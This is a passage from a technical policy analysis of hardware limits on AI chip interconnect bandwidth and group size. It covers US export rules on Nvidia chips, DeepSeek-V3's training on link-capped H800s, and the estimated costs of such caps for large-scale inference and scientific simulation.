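Researchers disagree about whether low-communication training has made link limits obsolete. Scher and Thiergart intended their 1 Mb/s limit to keep training prohibitively slow even if distributed methods improved and owners tried to subvert it. They reasoned that the gap between gradient traffic and text traffic was large enough to allow for much better training methods and still leave a hundredfold margin.

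Al Ramiah and colleagues take the opposite view in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, their 2025 proposal for a "Compute Pause Button" that would halt large training runs. They argue that the hundredfold reduction Douillard and colleagues achieved undermines the core premise of limiting links. They expect the value of fixed sets to fall quickly as methods improve, and would use such limits only together with mechanisms that track or limit total compute over time.

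The cited evidence is weaker against Scher and Thiergart's limit than against a higher one. Streaming DiLoCo still needed 1 to 5 Gbit/s in simulation, 1,000 to 5,000 times their limit of 1 Mb/s. A hundredfold saving is also far smaller than the 10,000-fold saving they assumed. The evidence does show that training can get around limits of about 1 GB/s, the level American officials brought up.

Other objections are about finding distributed runs, not slowing them down. Ansari thinks the trend is bad for any mechanism that depends on seeing large clusters, and suggests that frontier training could become harder to detect physically within a decade. He also reports Mueller's more radical view that AI compute is simply distributed computing and that governing it would require unrealistic control over computing in general. Rahman adds that a regulator who found one participating site might be unable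 to prove that it belonged to a larger run. A bandwidth cap inside the chip would work without anyone finding the run, so these objections apply more to monitoring than to local rules.

Distributed runs may also be easier to interrupt than their reputation suggests, because some rely on central services. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged updates through Cloudflare's storage service. *Agora* describes a single service that screens everyone who asks to join, because unsuitable or malicious participants could spoil the training. Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no training system was yet fully decentralised, although some developers were aiming for that. An authority could act against a central service, but only after learning of the run.

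Kryś and colleagues think it is unclear whether low-communication training can keep up with the frontier, and they stress that it changes where the compute can be located without reducing how much is needed. Large companies can adopt any improvement that helps smaller competitors and will still have more chips. These points are a good reason to keep controlling the supply of chips, but they don't show that limiting the links between chips would contain an owner who already has thousands.

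For the part of training that exchanges updates, the published results still support Scher and Thiergart, provided the limit stays near 1 Mb/s in both directions. Covenant-72B could not have finished in a reasonable time at that speed, and larger models would need to move more data per exchange. Al Ramiah and colleagues have the stronger case on total compute, because no limit that lets a group serve customers can stop it from generating text for later training. They propose tracking or limiting total compute as well. A cap on each chip would do part of that locally, but they warn that developers could divide a run into parts that each stay under the cap. They say detecting this may require coordinated verification across systems, which would bring back the aggregation that local rules were meant to avoid.

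## What happened when export rules capped the links between chips?

US export controls have come closest to a real trial of a limit on each chip's links. From October 2022 to October 2023, a company could normally sell China an AI chip of any speed without a licence if its links to other chips were slow enough. Nvidia made two chips to fit that rule, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained a near-frontier model on one of them. The rule was meant to slow China's military use of AI and supercomputers, not to limit the compute of any training run. Still, it is the only case in which a government allowed fast chips on the condition that their links were slow and developers then had time to respond.

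### The 2022 test

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted a chip only if it met two conditions. Its "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate", which counts all data entering and leaving the chip except traffic with ordinary memory, had to be at least 600 GB/s. Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processed, also had to be at least 4,800. A chip reaches this threshold with 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 600 trillion 8-bit ones. Selling a restricted chip to China required a licence, and the Bureau's default was to refuse most applications.

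The test covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the higher transfer rate, so a software setting that the buyer could reverse would not have exempted a chip. The Bureau assumed the highest figure that the maker claimed in a manual or brochure and did not plan to measure the rate.

The rules restricted only chips that exceeded both limits, so Nvidia could choose which feature to cut. Its A100 scored 4,992, barely over the speed limit, but the H100 scored 15,824 and would have had to lose about 70% of its speed to get under it. Nvidia cut the links instead. The table uses Nvidia's published figures and includes two later chips, the H20 and the H200.

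| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Links to other GPUs (GB/s, both directions) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 600 | 2.0 | Restricted in 2022 |
| A800 | 312 | 400 | 2.0 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H100 | 989 | 900 | 3.4 | Restricted in 2022 |
| H800 | 989 | 400 | 3.4 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 148 | 900 | 4.0 | Allowed until April 2025, then by licence |
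| H200 | 989 | 900 | 4.8 | Case-by-case licensing from January 2026 |

The A800's link speed was a third lower than the A100's, and the H800's was 56% lower than the H100's. The H800's PCIe connection to its server can carry another 128 GB/s, bringing its total to 528 GB/s, still under the limit.

Nvidia confirmed the A800 about a month after the rule came out. Petrie and Aarne estimated that building checking hardware into chips would take one to four years, but the A800 didn't have to check anything. It had slower links and could connect to any number of compatible devices. The cap needed no keys, membership list or contact with an authority after the sale, so it was similar to a top speed that a maker locks into a chip, except that it limited the links instead of arithmetic.

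### Why the Bureau dropped the link test

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrote the test. The Bureau explained that it had learned of chips outside the 2022 limits that were "nearly comparable" for training AI models. It did not name the A800 and H800 there, but the description fits them.

Under the new test, a chip fell into the most restricted class if it met either of two conditions:

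- total processing performance (much the same score as in 2022) of 4,800 or more;
- total processing performance of 1,600 or more, together with a performance density of at least 5.92. Performance density is the first figure divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

A lower class covered weaker datacentre chips, which some exporters could sell after notifying the Bureau. Neither class depended on link speed. The A800 and H800 both scored above 4,800, so the first condition alone covered them.

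In the published rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security told one commenter that it had retained the transfer-rate condition. This looks like a drafting error, because the new test contains no such condition. The Bureau's press release also lists interconnect bandwidth as a parameter that it removed, citing public comments, recent technology and a review of the first rule's effects.

The Bureau also used the density condition to stop buyers from combining several small chips in place of a large one, since three chips that score 1,600 each match one that scores 4,800. A link limit addresses the same problem by making small chips hard to combine. The Bureau chose to restrict the small chips instead, which is easier to check because an official needs only the chip's specifications. However, the rule also stops sales to customers who would never have combined the chips.

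### A request for chips that cannot be joined in large numbers

The Bureau was still considering limits on connections. In the same 2023 document, it asked the public for technical solutions that would stop restricted chips "from being used in conjunction with large numbers of other such items" to train powerful models. Chips with such a safeguard could be exempt from the controls.

The Bureau's example was a product with up to 256 accelerators joined by fast links, with communication to anything outside capped at 1 GB/s. Each device would prove its identity to the others with a cryptographic signature, using a private key stored in tamper-proof hardware. This is essentially the fixed set. RAND's working paper *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* was very probably a response to the Bureau's question, because its subtitle repeats the question's heading almost word for word. The Bureau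 also asked what such products would cost, how long they would take to reach the market and whether anyone would buy them. It does not seem to have created an exemption of this kind.

The 1 GB/s limit applies to the "product or set", so all 256 accelerators would share it. It has to hold in only one direction, so data could enter at full speed as long as it left slowly. Even so, the limit is loose by the standard of current training methods. Each participant in the Covenant-72B run sent out an update of about 2 GB roughly every 20 minutes, which would take about two seconds at 1 GB/s.

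The group in the example is also large. At peak 16-bit speed, 256 H100s could perform 8×10^24 FLOP in a year without using chips outside the group. The Bureau wanted to permit training "at a small or medium scale", which was a reasonable description of that much compute by the standards of 2023. DeepSeek's model, published a year later, took less than half as much compute to train.

### DeepSeek-V3 on capped chips

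DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with a cluster of 2,048 H800s. Pre-training took 2.664 million GPU-hours, or about 54 days on that cluster. Extending the length of text the model could handle took another 119,000 GPU-hours, and post-training took 5,000.

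The widely repeated cost of $5.6 million is 2.788 million GPU-hours multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek stated that this figure excludes earlier research and experiments.

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng et al., 2025) puts the model's training compute at about 250 billion operations per token. Over 14.8 trillion training tokens, that comes to 3.7×10^24 FLOP. The rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token gives 3.3×10^24, so the first estimate is plausible. That estimate is nearly four times the treaty draft's ceiling and a little over a third of the European threshold.

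DeepSeek reported that the model performed about as well as the leading closed models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It also released the weights, so others could test the model themselves.

### How DeepSeek worked around the slower links

Zhao and colleagues describe the cut in link speed as a significant challenge and explain how they designed the model and its training around it. The H800's 400 GB/s is the sum of both directions, so each chip could send 200 GB/s to the other seven in its server in theory and about 160 GB/s in practice. Each chip also had its own 400 Gbit/s network connection to the rest of the cluster, which could carry 50 GB/s in theory and about 40 GB/s in practice.

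DeepSeek first avoided tensor parallelism during training because the links were slow. Each chip then had to hold whole matrices, which required careful use of memory. DeepSeek relied instead on pipeline parallelism, with a schedule called DualPipe that lets chips compute on one batch while they exchange data for another.

The remaining traffic came mostly from the experts, the model's parallel blocks. Different chips hold different experts, so in almost every layer each token's intermediate results have to travel to the chips that hold its experts and back. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to eight experts out of 256, plus one that all tokens share. In the layout that Zhao and colleagues describe, the 256 experts are split evenly across eight servers. If a token's eight experts were all on different servers, the network would have to carry eight copies of its data.

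The developers therefore changed the model so that each token could use experts on at most four servers. They sent one copy of the token to each of those servers over the network, then used the faster links inside the server to pass it on to the experts. This halved the worst-case network traffic. They also sent the outgoing data as 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, which halved that part again, but kept 16 bits for the returning results because accuracy suffered otherwise.

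These measures left less of the chip for computing, because up to 20 of the H800's 132 main processing units had to manage the traffic during training. Zhao and colleagues recommend that future chips have dedicated circuits for the job. They also complain that routing data between the two kinds of link complicated the software.

### How much the slower links mattered

A training run's total compute depends on the number of chips, their peak speed, their utilisation and the running time. The 2022 rule left all of these alone except utilisation, which slower links could reduce. An owner who lost a third of their cluster's utilisation could make up the difference by running it 50% longer.

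Even a loss of utilisation is hard to find in DeepSeek's case. Dividing its 3.7×10^24 FLOP of pre-training compute by the chip-hours used gives about 390 trillion FLOP/s per chip, or 39% of the H800's 16-bit peak. Meta got about 400 trillion FLOP/s from each H100, which has full-speed links, when it trained Llama 3.1 405B.

That comparison makes the H800 look better than it should. DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast, and its utilisation was only about 20% of the 8-bit peak. Sparse models are also harder to run efficiently than dense ones like Llama, regardless of link speed. Nobody has published a run of the same model on H100s, so it is unknown how much of the shortfall the slower links caused. Their effect could be quite large, but DeepSeek was still able to complete the run.

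The number of chips limited DeepSeek's compute more than the cap on links did. Zhao and colleagues write that their network design could in theory support 16,384 GPUs, but that "policy and regulatory constraints", which they do not specify, kept the cluster to just over 2,000. At the same speed per chip, a cluster of 16,384 would have passed 10^25 FLOP in about 18 days and 10^26 in six months. DeepSeek's actual cluster would need almost five months for the first and four years for the second. If the constraint was the supply of chips, then controls on sales limited DeepSeek's compute more than the cap on links did.

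A partial cap on the links within a group of chips, with no limit on how many chips may join, did not prevent a training run of nearly 4×10^24 FLOP, and there is little reason to expect it would prevent a larger one.

It is much weaker evidence about the rules that O'Gara and colleagues or Scher and Thiergart propose. The export rule did not limit the size of a group or noticeably restrict traffic between groups, since DeepSeek's network connections were as fast per chip as those Meta used with its H100s. One of DeepSeek's eight-chip servers could send 400 GB/s to the rest of the cluster, 400 times the limit in the Bureau's example and 3.2 million times Scher and Thiergart's 1 Mb/s limit.

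DeepSeek's design would not have worked under a limit as low as 1 Mb/s. With about 7,000 numbers per token, up to four servers per layer and about 60 layers, each token generates up to roughly 10 MB of traffic between servers, counting both the forward and backward passes. At 1 Mb/s, a server would process one token every 80 seconds. A developer would need to use low-communication training, with groups of chips large enough to hold the whole model.

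A generous fixed set would not have prevented the run either. One group of 256 H800s, the size in the Bureau's example, could have done all of DeepSeek-V3's pre-training arithmetic in about 14 months at the per-chip speed DeepSeek achieved. That would have been slow, but it would not have required any link outside the group.

### The H20 and the argument over inference chips

After the Bureau's rules no longer limited link speed, Nvidia reversed its earlier choice. Its next chip for China, the H20, had the full 900 GB/s links of an H100 but only 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed. The H20's total processing performance was 2,368 and its density about 2.9, just below the limits that would have required a notification or licence.

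This kind of restriction is more useful for a compute threshold. An owner would need about 13,700 H20s to match DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s at the same utilisation. An isolated group of 128 H20s could perform only 6×10^23 FLOP in a year at its 16-bit peak, below even the treaty draft's ceiling, whereas 128 H100s pass that ceiling in three months. But the H20 rule limited the speed of each chip and not the number of chips, so an owner with enough money could still buy 13,700.

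Critics of the H20 worried instead about inference, for which the chip was strong despite its slow arithmetic. The speed at which a model writes an answer depends heavily on how fast the chip can read its memory, and the H20 had more memory bandwidth than the H100. Nvidia and its supporters replied that a ban would hand the Chinese market to local suppliers such as Huawei.

The critics' case became stronger as developers turned to reasoning models. Post-training took only 0.2% of DeepSeek-V3's GPU-hours, so faster inference would hardly have helped that run. But in reinforcement learning for reasoning models, Zhao and colleagues call how fast a model can generate sample answers a critical bottleneck. A rule that slows only arithmetic leaves that part of training fairly unrestricted.

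In April 2025 Nvidia told investors that the US government would require a licence to sell the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. This made link speed a criterion again, 18 months after the Bureau had dropped it. The government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

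The restriction didn't last long. In July the administration told Nvidia that it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales. Meanwhile, Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the chip. In December President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers.

### The January 2026 rule

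The Bureau put that decision into regulation in January 2026. It replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 is well below both limits, at 15,824 and 4,800 GB/s.

Before export, an independent laboratory in the United States must now test the chip and confirm its specifications, which again include the speed of its links. In 2022 the Bureau relied on the maker's brochure. But a chip's eligibility depends on its arithmetic and memory, with no limit on its links, so an H200 can go to China with the full 900 GB/s that the H800 was not allowed. Independent testing of link speed would be useful in any future cap, though it would confirm only how fast the links are when the chip leaves the factory, not whether an owner could later alter them.

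US policy on these chips changed in April, July and December 2025, so the terms of January 2026 may not last. They show how far the approach had moved from limiting what each chip can do. One condition limits the combined processing performance of a product shipped to China to half of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United States. No chip can check this limit, so the exporter has to add up its sales, and the Bureau has to trust or verify the total.

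## What would the limits cost large-scale inference?

Rules built into AI chips would also restrict the chips that only run finished models for users. How much the rules would hinder this work depends on how many chips must work closely together to serve one model, and on how much data must move in and out of that group.

### Fitting a trillion parameters into memory

A language model answers in two stages. The first, prefill, processes the whole prompt at once, and its speed depends mainly on the chips' arithmetic speed. The second, decode, generates one token at a time, and memory speed matters more. Each layer stores intermediate results for earlier tokens in a KV cache, so the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for every new token. A group of chips therefore needs enough memory for the weights and a KV cache for each active user.

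Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about a trillion parameters, which take up 500 GB at four bits each. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), a paper from Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, measures the cache of another trillion-parameter model, and its figures imply that the cache grows by about 17 KB per token. Only one layer in four of that model has a cache that grows with the conversation, whereas every layer of K2.5 does, so K2.5's cache should need about 69 KB per token.

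DeepSeek's published figures for its own service show how many users share a group. According to the Chinese-language site Wenxuecity (2025), which reproduced them, a server with eight H800s generated about 14,800 tokens per second, at 20 to 22 per user, which means it served about 700 users at once. Each user had about 5,000 cached tokens on average. The table applies this load to K2.5, using the 279 GB of memory per chip listed for NVIDIA's GB300 rack in *Mixture-of-Kittens* (Sul, Brown and colleagues, 2026).

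| What the group holds | Memory | H100s needed | GB300 chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2.5's weights | 500 GB | 7 | 2 |
| Weights, plus caches for 700 chat users with 5,000 tokens each | 740 GB | 10 | 3 |
| Weights, plus caches for 100 agent sessions of 100,000 tokens each | 1,190 GB | 15 | 5 |

These are minimums, since the chips also need working space. The larger Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, takes up 1.4 TB at four bits, which would not fit on 16 H100s but would fit on six GB300 chips. Scher and Thiergart point out that an authority could deliberately keep groups small to stop large models from running. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, does not fit on eight H100s in 16-bit numbers.

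### Why larger groups serve more users per chip

K2.5 has 384 experts in each of its 60 mixture-of-experts layers and uses eight per layer for each token. When the model serves hundreds of users at once, nearly every expert is used at every step, so the chips have to read all 500 GB of weights from memory each time they generate one token per user. In a group of eight GB300 chips, each chip holds 62.5 GB of weights and reads 8 TB per second, so reading its share takes 7.8 milliseconds.

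If each user receives 100 tokens per second, a step can last only 10 milliseconds. Eight chips would have about 2 milliseconds left to read the users' caches and 32 chips would have 8 milliseconds, so the larger group could serve almost four times as many users per chip. At 20 tokens per second, a step lasts 50 milliseconds, and the larger group's advantage shrinks to about 14%.

At 100 tokens per second, the same calculation for DeepSeek-R1 at four bits gives groups of 32 chips a 1.8-fold advantage over groups of eight. NVIDIA reports a gain of up to 1.8-fold for the same comparison. The match may be partly luck, because the calculation ignores the time chips spend exchanging data.

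Other comparisons show larger gains but don't isolate group size. SemiAnalysis measured 12,587 tokens per second per chip for K2.5 on a 72-chip rack and 4,021 on an eight-chip server. The rack's best result used only eight chips for writing, so much of the difference probably comes from the rest of the setup. SemiAnalysis' *Wide expert parallelism* reports up to a 4.4-fold advantage for the rack on DeepSeek-R1 at 125 tokens per second per user.

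DeepSeek spreads its experts much further. Mishra's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) reports that a writing unit has 18 servers with 144 chips in all, so each chip holds about two of the model's 256 experts per layer. DeepSeek says in *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025) that this lets it process larger batches and read less memory per chip.

Spreading experts this widely requires fast links. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) calculates that 1 GB/s of link speed is enough for every 6.1 trillion FLOP/s of computing. At that ratio, a Blackwell chip running 8-bit arithmetic at its peak of about 5,000 trillion FLOP/s would need around 800 GB/s. Sul and colleagues give 900 GB/s in each direction for the links inside a GB300 rack and 100 GB/s for the network outside.

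Generating output tokens uses much less than a chip's peak arithmetic, so ordinary datacentre networks can carry the traffic between chips that share a model's experts. DeepSeek's 144 chips have fast links only within each server, and vLLM, an open-source serving project, reports 2,200 tokens per second per H200 across several servers. But limits between 1 Mb/s and 1 GB/s per group are far too low for this traffic, so all the chips that share a model's experts would have to be in one group.

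### Caps of 16, 72 and 128 chips

The next table estimates how many users per chip a group could serve, relative to a group of 128, using the memory-reading calculation. It assumes GB300 chips and four-bit weights. The last column gives the most computation the group could perform in a year at its 16-bit peak.

| Cap | K2.5 at 100 tokens/s per user | K2.5 at 20 tokens/s | K3 at 100 tokens/s | K3 at 20 tokens/s | Most FLOP in a year |
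|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 chips | 64% | 93% | Out of reach | 80% | 1.3×10^24 |
| 72 chips | 96% | 99% | 88% | 98% | 5.7×10^24 |
| 128 chips | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.0×10^25 |

A cap of 16 would have little effect on slow chat but a large effect on fast answers from the largest models. K3 could not reach 100 tokens per second if served in the simplest way, but it could with techniques that produce several tokens per step. Even under this cap, a group could pass the treaty draft's ceiling in less than ten months. The two larger caps would barely affect today's services, but they would allow four to eight times as much training.

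The limits would slow older chips more, because they read memory more slowly. With K2.5 on 16 H100s, reading the weights would take about 9 of the 10 milliseconds available at the higher speed. Operators do run small groups, though. In LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025), engineers served DeepSeek-R1 on H20s, using eight chips to read prompts and 16 to write. They kept the writing group small partly so that a failure would affect fewer chips. Each server read 16,500 tokens per second or wrote 5,700. The two groups together had 24 chips, which would still exceed a cap of 16.

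A cap on group size that barely limits inference now may limit it more later. Sul and colleagues note that NVIDIA's roadmap includes groups of 144, 576 and 1,152 chips, and *Beyond the Buzz* (2025), an analysis of split serving, reports that larger groups consistently improved performance. By the memory-reading calculation, going from 72 chips to 1,152 would add about 9% for K2.5 and 30% for K3 at 100 tokens per second, and more for larger models.

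### What has to cross the edge of a group

The effect of the second limit, on bandwidth between groups, depends heavily on what a service sends. The table gives transfer times at 1 Mb/s, at the 11 Mb/s that a GB300 rack needs for uncompressed text, and at the 1 GB/s in the American proposal.

| Item | Size | At 1 Mb/s | At 11 Mb/s | At 1 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text of a 128,000-token session | 0.3 MB | 2.4 seconds | 0.2 seconds | Under 1 millisecond |
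| One picture | 1 MB | 8 seconds | 0.7 seconds | 1 millisecond |
| Cache for the same session, in Moonshot's measured model | 2.4 GB | 5.4 hours | 29 minutes | 2.4 seconds |
| K2.5's weights at 4 bits | 500 GB | 46 days | 4.2 days | 8 minutes |
| Llama 3.1 405B's weights at 16 bits | 810 GB | 75 days | 6.8 days | 14 minutes |

Text is the smallest item, but a busy group handles a lot of it. In 24 hours in February 2025, DeepSeek's service received 608 billion tokens and generated 168 billion, using 227 servers on average. At 18 bits per token, that is about 127 Mb/s in and 35 Mb/s out for the whole service, which a good household fibre connection could carry. If the servers were divided into groups of 128 chips, each group would average about 8.9 Mb/s in and 2.5 Mb/s out.

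Under a 1 Mb/s limit, each group could therefore have handled only about 11% of its actual load. Scher and Thiergart's estimate of text traffic was much lower because they used a dense model that processed about 310 input tokens per second per chip. DeepSeek's servers processed about 9,200 per second per chip, including cached tokens. In LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), one eight-H100 server processed 52,300 input tokens per second, and that input alone would nearly fill a 1 Mb/s link.

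Operators could reduce this traffic in a few ways. Compressing text to less than one bit per token, which Scher and Thiergart think is possible, would bring DeepSeek's load under 1 Mb/s. Groups could also store earlier conversation turns so that users' software wouldn't have to resend them. More than half of DeepSeek's input was text it had already processed. For operators with unusually high throughput, Scher and Thiergart suggest smaller groups, which would need less bandwidth but generate text less efficiently.

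### Reading prompts on separate machines

Large services increasingly use one set of chips to read prompts and another to write answers, because the two stages need different hardware and interfere with each other when they share it. The reading chips must send the cache to the writing chips. *Beyond the Buzz* concludes that existing datacentre networks can handle this traffic. A strict limit on communication between groups of chips would leave too little bandwidth for it.

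In tests by the Moonshot and Tsinghua researchers, eight H200s reading 32,000-token prompts produced cache at 60 Gb/s with MiniMax-M2.5, which stores a full cache in every layer. The rate was 2.6 Gb/s with Ring-2.5-1T, a trillion-parameter model that stores a growing cache in only one layer out of eight. Better designs have cut the traffic more than 20-fold, but even 2.6 Gb/s is 2,600 times the 1 Mb/s limit.

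The researchers also estimated what an operator would gain by running the stages in separate datacentres. They modelled 32 H200s that read the longer prompts and 64 H20s that handled everything else. The H200s sent out an average of 13 Gb/s, well within the 100 Gb/s connection but above the American proposal's 1 GB/s (8 Gb/s). Throughput was 54% higher than with 96 H20s, but the mixed system cost more. At equal cost the gain was about 15%, so an operator that had to give up this arrangement would lose about 13% of its output. The researchers derived these figures from measured chip speeds and a model of the traffic, not from a running service.

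Most operators could avoid the loss by keeping both stages inside one group, as SemiAnalysis's K2.5 test does on a single rack. This is harder with a cap of 16 chips, because each stage needs its own copy of the weights. Two copies of K2.5 would leave only 280 GB of memory free across 16 H100s. *RAPID-Serve* (2026) warns that splitting the stages can be counterproductive with only one to a few servers, so a small group might do better without splitting them.

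The limits would hamper large-scale inference more if chips became more specialised. NVIDIA has announced a Rubin variant for processing long prompts, and other chips are built to generate text quickly. Under a bandwidth limit, an operator could combine the two types only if a manufacturer had put both in one group.

### Cached context for long sessions

Agents that write code or do research may send a model dozens of requests in one session, each with a longer history than the last. Operators save the cache between requests so the model doesn't have to process the history again. Long sessions need tens or hundreds of gigabytes of cache, according to *KVServe* (2026), so operators keep the cache in ordinary memory, on disks or in a shared store on the network. DeepSeek took 56% of its input tokens from a disk cache. Its file system can deliver more than 40 GiB/s of cache to each server, according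 to DeepSeek's *open infra index*.

If none of that cache had been available, DeepSeek's chips would have had to read 608 billion tokens that day instead of 266 billion, about 2.3 times as many. A limit between groups would not make this extra reading necessary, because an operator could put the disks inside the group and always send each user back to the same group. Keeping a session on a single machine is not enough by itself. In a simulation in *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026), the machine's memory no longer held the history for 7.6% of requests. Disks within the group would cover most of these cases.

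A difficulty remains when a user's usual group is full or out of service. Another group could not fetch the cache in a reasonable time, but if it has the same model, it could receive the text and recompute the whole cache. Sending 128,000 tokens of text at 1 Mb/s would take 2.4 seconds, and eight H200s took 7.4 seconds to read that many in the Moonshot tests, so the user would wait about ten seconds.

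New designs make the cache smaller, but it would still be slow to send. DeepSeek reports that V4's cache for a million tokens is about 2% of the size it would be under a common older design. For V4-Pro, that is roughly 5 GB, which would take 11 hours to send at 1 Mb/s, compared with 18 seconds for the text itself.

### Loading weights

Loading a model is the largest transfer. Llama 3.1 405B would take 75 days to load at 1 Mb/s, which is why Scher and Thiergart proposed a fast period every 48 hours or so. At their proposed switch's fast setting of 400 Gb/s, loading it would take about 16 seconds.

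They don't specify how long the fast period would last, but its length matters a great deal. If it lasted an hour, an owner with 200,000 H100s could train jointly for one forty-eighth of the time. At the speed of Meta's Llama run, that would add up to about 5×10^25 FLOP in a year, five times the European threshold.

If the rule instead allowed a fixed amount of data, such as one copy of Llama every two days, the average rate would be about 37 Mb/s, far above the 1 Mb/s limit. But the data would arrive in one burst, and training needs regular exchanges. Groups could use these bursts to exchange updates about 180 times a year, compared with about 485 over the slow link in the earlier Llama example. A limit on data would therefore weaken the restriction on training much less than a limit on time would.

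Fast periods also make the rule less local, because inspectors would have to check the switch. A chip could instead count incoming bytes against a daily allowance, but its maker would have to guess how large future models will be. The one-way rule discussed earlier would avoid both problems.

With either fast periods or an allowance, operators could keep several models on disks inside each group, so they would need a fast transfer only for a new model. They would still have to wait up to two days to install an urgent correction.

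Operators would also lose some flexibility in how they use their chips. DeepSeek used 278 servers for inference at its busiest and fewer at night, when it moved the spare ones to research and training. Under a strict limit, those chips could train only what fits in one group.

### Services that would work, slow down or stop

The table estimates what a group of 128 H800s could do with DeepSeek's text traffic. For other services, it assumes 24 kb/s per voice call, 1 MB per picture and 5 Mb/s for high-definition video.

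| Service | 1 Mb/s both ways | Fast in, 1 Mb/s out | 11 Mb/s both ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text chat and coding help, uncompressed | 11% of DeepSeek's load | 40% of DeepSeek's load | Unaffected |
| Voice calls | About 40 at once | About 40 at once | About 450 at once |
| Reading users' pictures | 450 an hour | Unaffected | 5,000 an hour |
| Making pictures | 450 an hour | 450 an hour | 5,000 an hour |
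| Live video | Impossible | Impossible | Two streams |
| Reading prompts for another group | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

Pictures are a problem even when the model only reads them. If a model represents a picture as 1,500 tokens, the same number of tokens of ordinary text would take up about 3 KB, but the picture file is 300 times as large. Converting the picture outside the group would make things worse. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, represents each token internally as 7,168 numbers, so the converted picture would take up about 21 MB.

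Scher and Thiergart suggest that most groups of chips could handle only text, while a few serve images and video under extra supervision. They also suggest limiting only what a group sends out, so that models could accept images and sound but answer in text. Another proposal is to set different limits for different groups based on what the owner says each is used for. An authority would then have to check those claims, and building limits into the chip was supposed to make such checks unnecessary. Scher and Thiergart accept that blocking image generation would be costly, but think this may be acceptable if the danger from large training runs is great enough.

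## What would the limits cost scientific computing?

Scientists run simulations on many of the chips that developers use for AI, so limits on groups and links would affect simulations too. O'Gara and colleagues think targeted rules could have minimal effects outside AI because high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023. But that share counts chips of every kind, and 291 of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers use accelerators, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026), which covers the TOP500 ranking of November 2026.

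Nobody seems to have measured how much the limits would hinder scientific computing. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warned that limits on chip networking could inadvertently affect other workloads and called for more research on the right bandwidth limit. Two years later, Ansari still found no quantitative analysis. Rough estimates are possible from published scaling tests, which show how a program's speed changes as it uses more chips.

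### What the chips in a simulation send one another

Some scientific work splits into independent jobs. A docking search tests each candidate drug against a protein separately, and an ensemble runs one forecast many times from slightly different starting points. Programs for weather, fluids and lattice physics divide space into regions, and each chip exchanges only the data at the edges of its region with the chips handling neighboring regions. Other programs depend on large Fourier transforms, which break a field into waves. Every wave depends on every point in space, so each chip must exchange data with all the others.

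The table gives a rough estimate for one program of each type.

| Program | Who exchanges data | What fits in a group of 72 | What fits in a group of 128 | Sharing one run between groups at 1 Mb/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ocean model, run as an ensemble | Nobody | 72 separate runs | 128 separate runs | Not needed |
| Global climate model | Neighbours | A grid of about 6.7 km | A grid of about 5 km | 22 minutes per step |
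| Simulation of an alloy | Every chip with every other | 1,200 grid points per side | 1,450 grid points per side | 27 hours per Fourier transform |

The ocean model comes from *FESOM2-JAX v1.0* (2026). One A100 can run its CORE2 configuration, simulating 21 years per day. Four A100s simulate 58 years per day, or 67% of what four separate chips would achieve, so an ensemble runs most efficiently with one simulation per chip. A group of 72 A100s could finish 72 copies of a 62-year simulation in three days, and a limit on group size would not slow this work because each copy runs on its own chip.

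Getting the results out is harder. At 1 Mb/s, the group could send about 32 GB in those three days, or 440 MB per run. Sending out a single copy of the 11.2 GiB that each run uses in memory would take more than a day. Scientists would have to analyse most of their results inside the group, unless the fast periods proposed for loading AI models also allowed data out.

### A climate model on thousands of chips

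*Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution* (Klocke, Frauen et al., 2025) describes the first global simulation of the atmosphere, ocean, land and carbon cycle on a 1.25 km grid. The simulation ran ICON, a weather and climate model, on up to 20,480 GH200s, Nvidia chips that combine a CPU with a GPU of the H100's generation. It covered 145.7 days per day of computing. At about 1 km, a model can represent the rising air that drives thunderstorms directly, while coarser models approximate it statistically.

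The smallest machine that could hold the model had 2,048 chips, or 16 groups of 128. If memory per grid cell stays the same on a coarser grid, one group of 128 could hold a 5 km version.

The limits would slow coarser models much less. A 10 km version without ocean biology and chemistry scaled efficiently up to about 160 chips, where it simulated 798 days per day. If speed is proportional to the number of chips below that point, a group of 128 would simulate a century in about 57 days and a group of 72 in 101, compared with 46 days on 160 chips. But some models are built for larger machines even on coarse grids. *SD3* (2026) reports tests of another global model that used 384 GPUs at 12 km and 24,576 at 1.5 km. The larger run kept 83.9% of the smaller run's efficiency.

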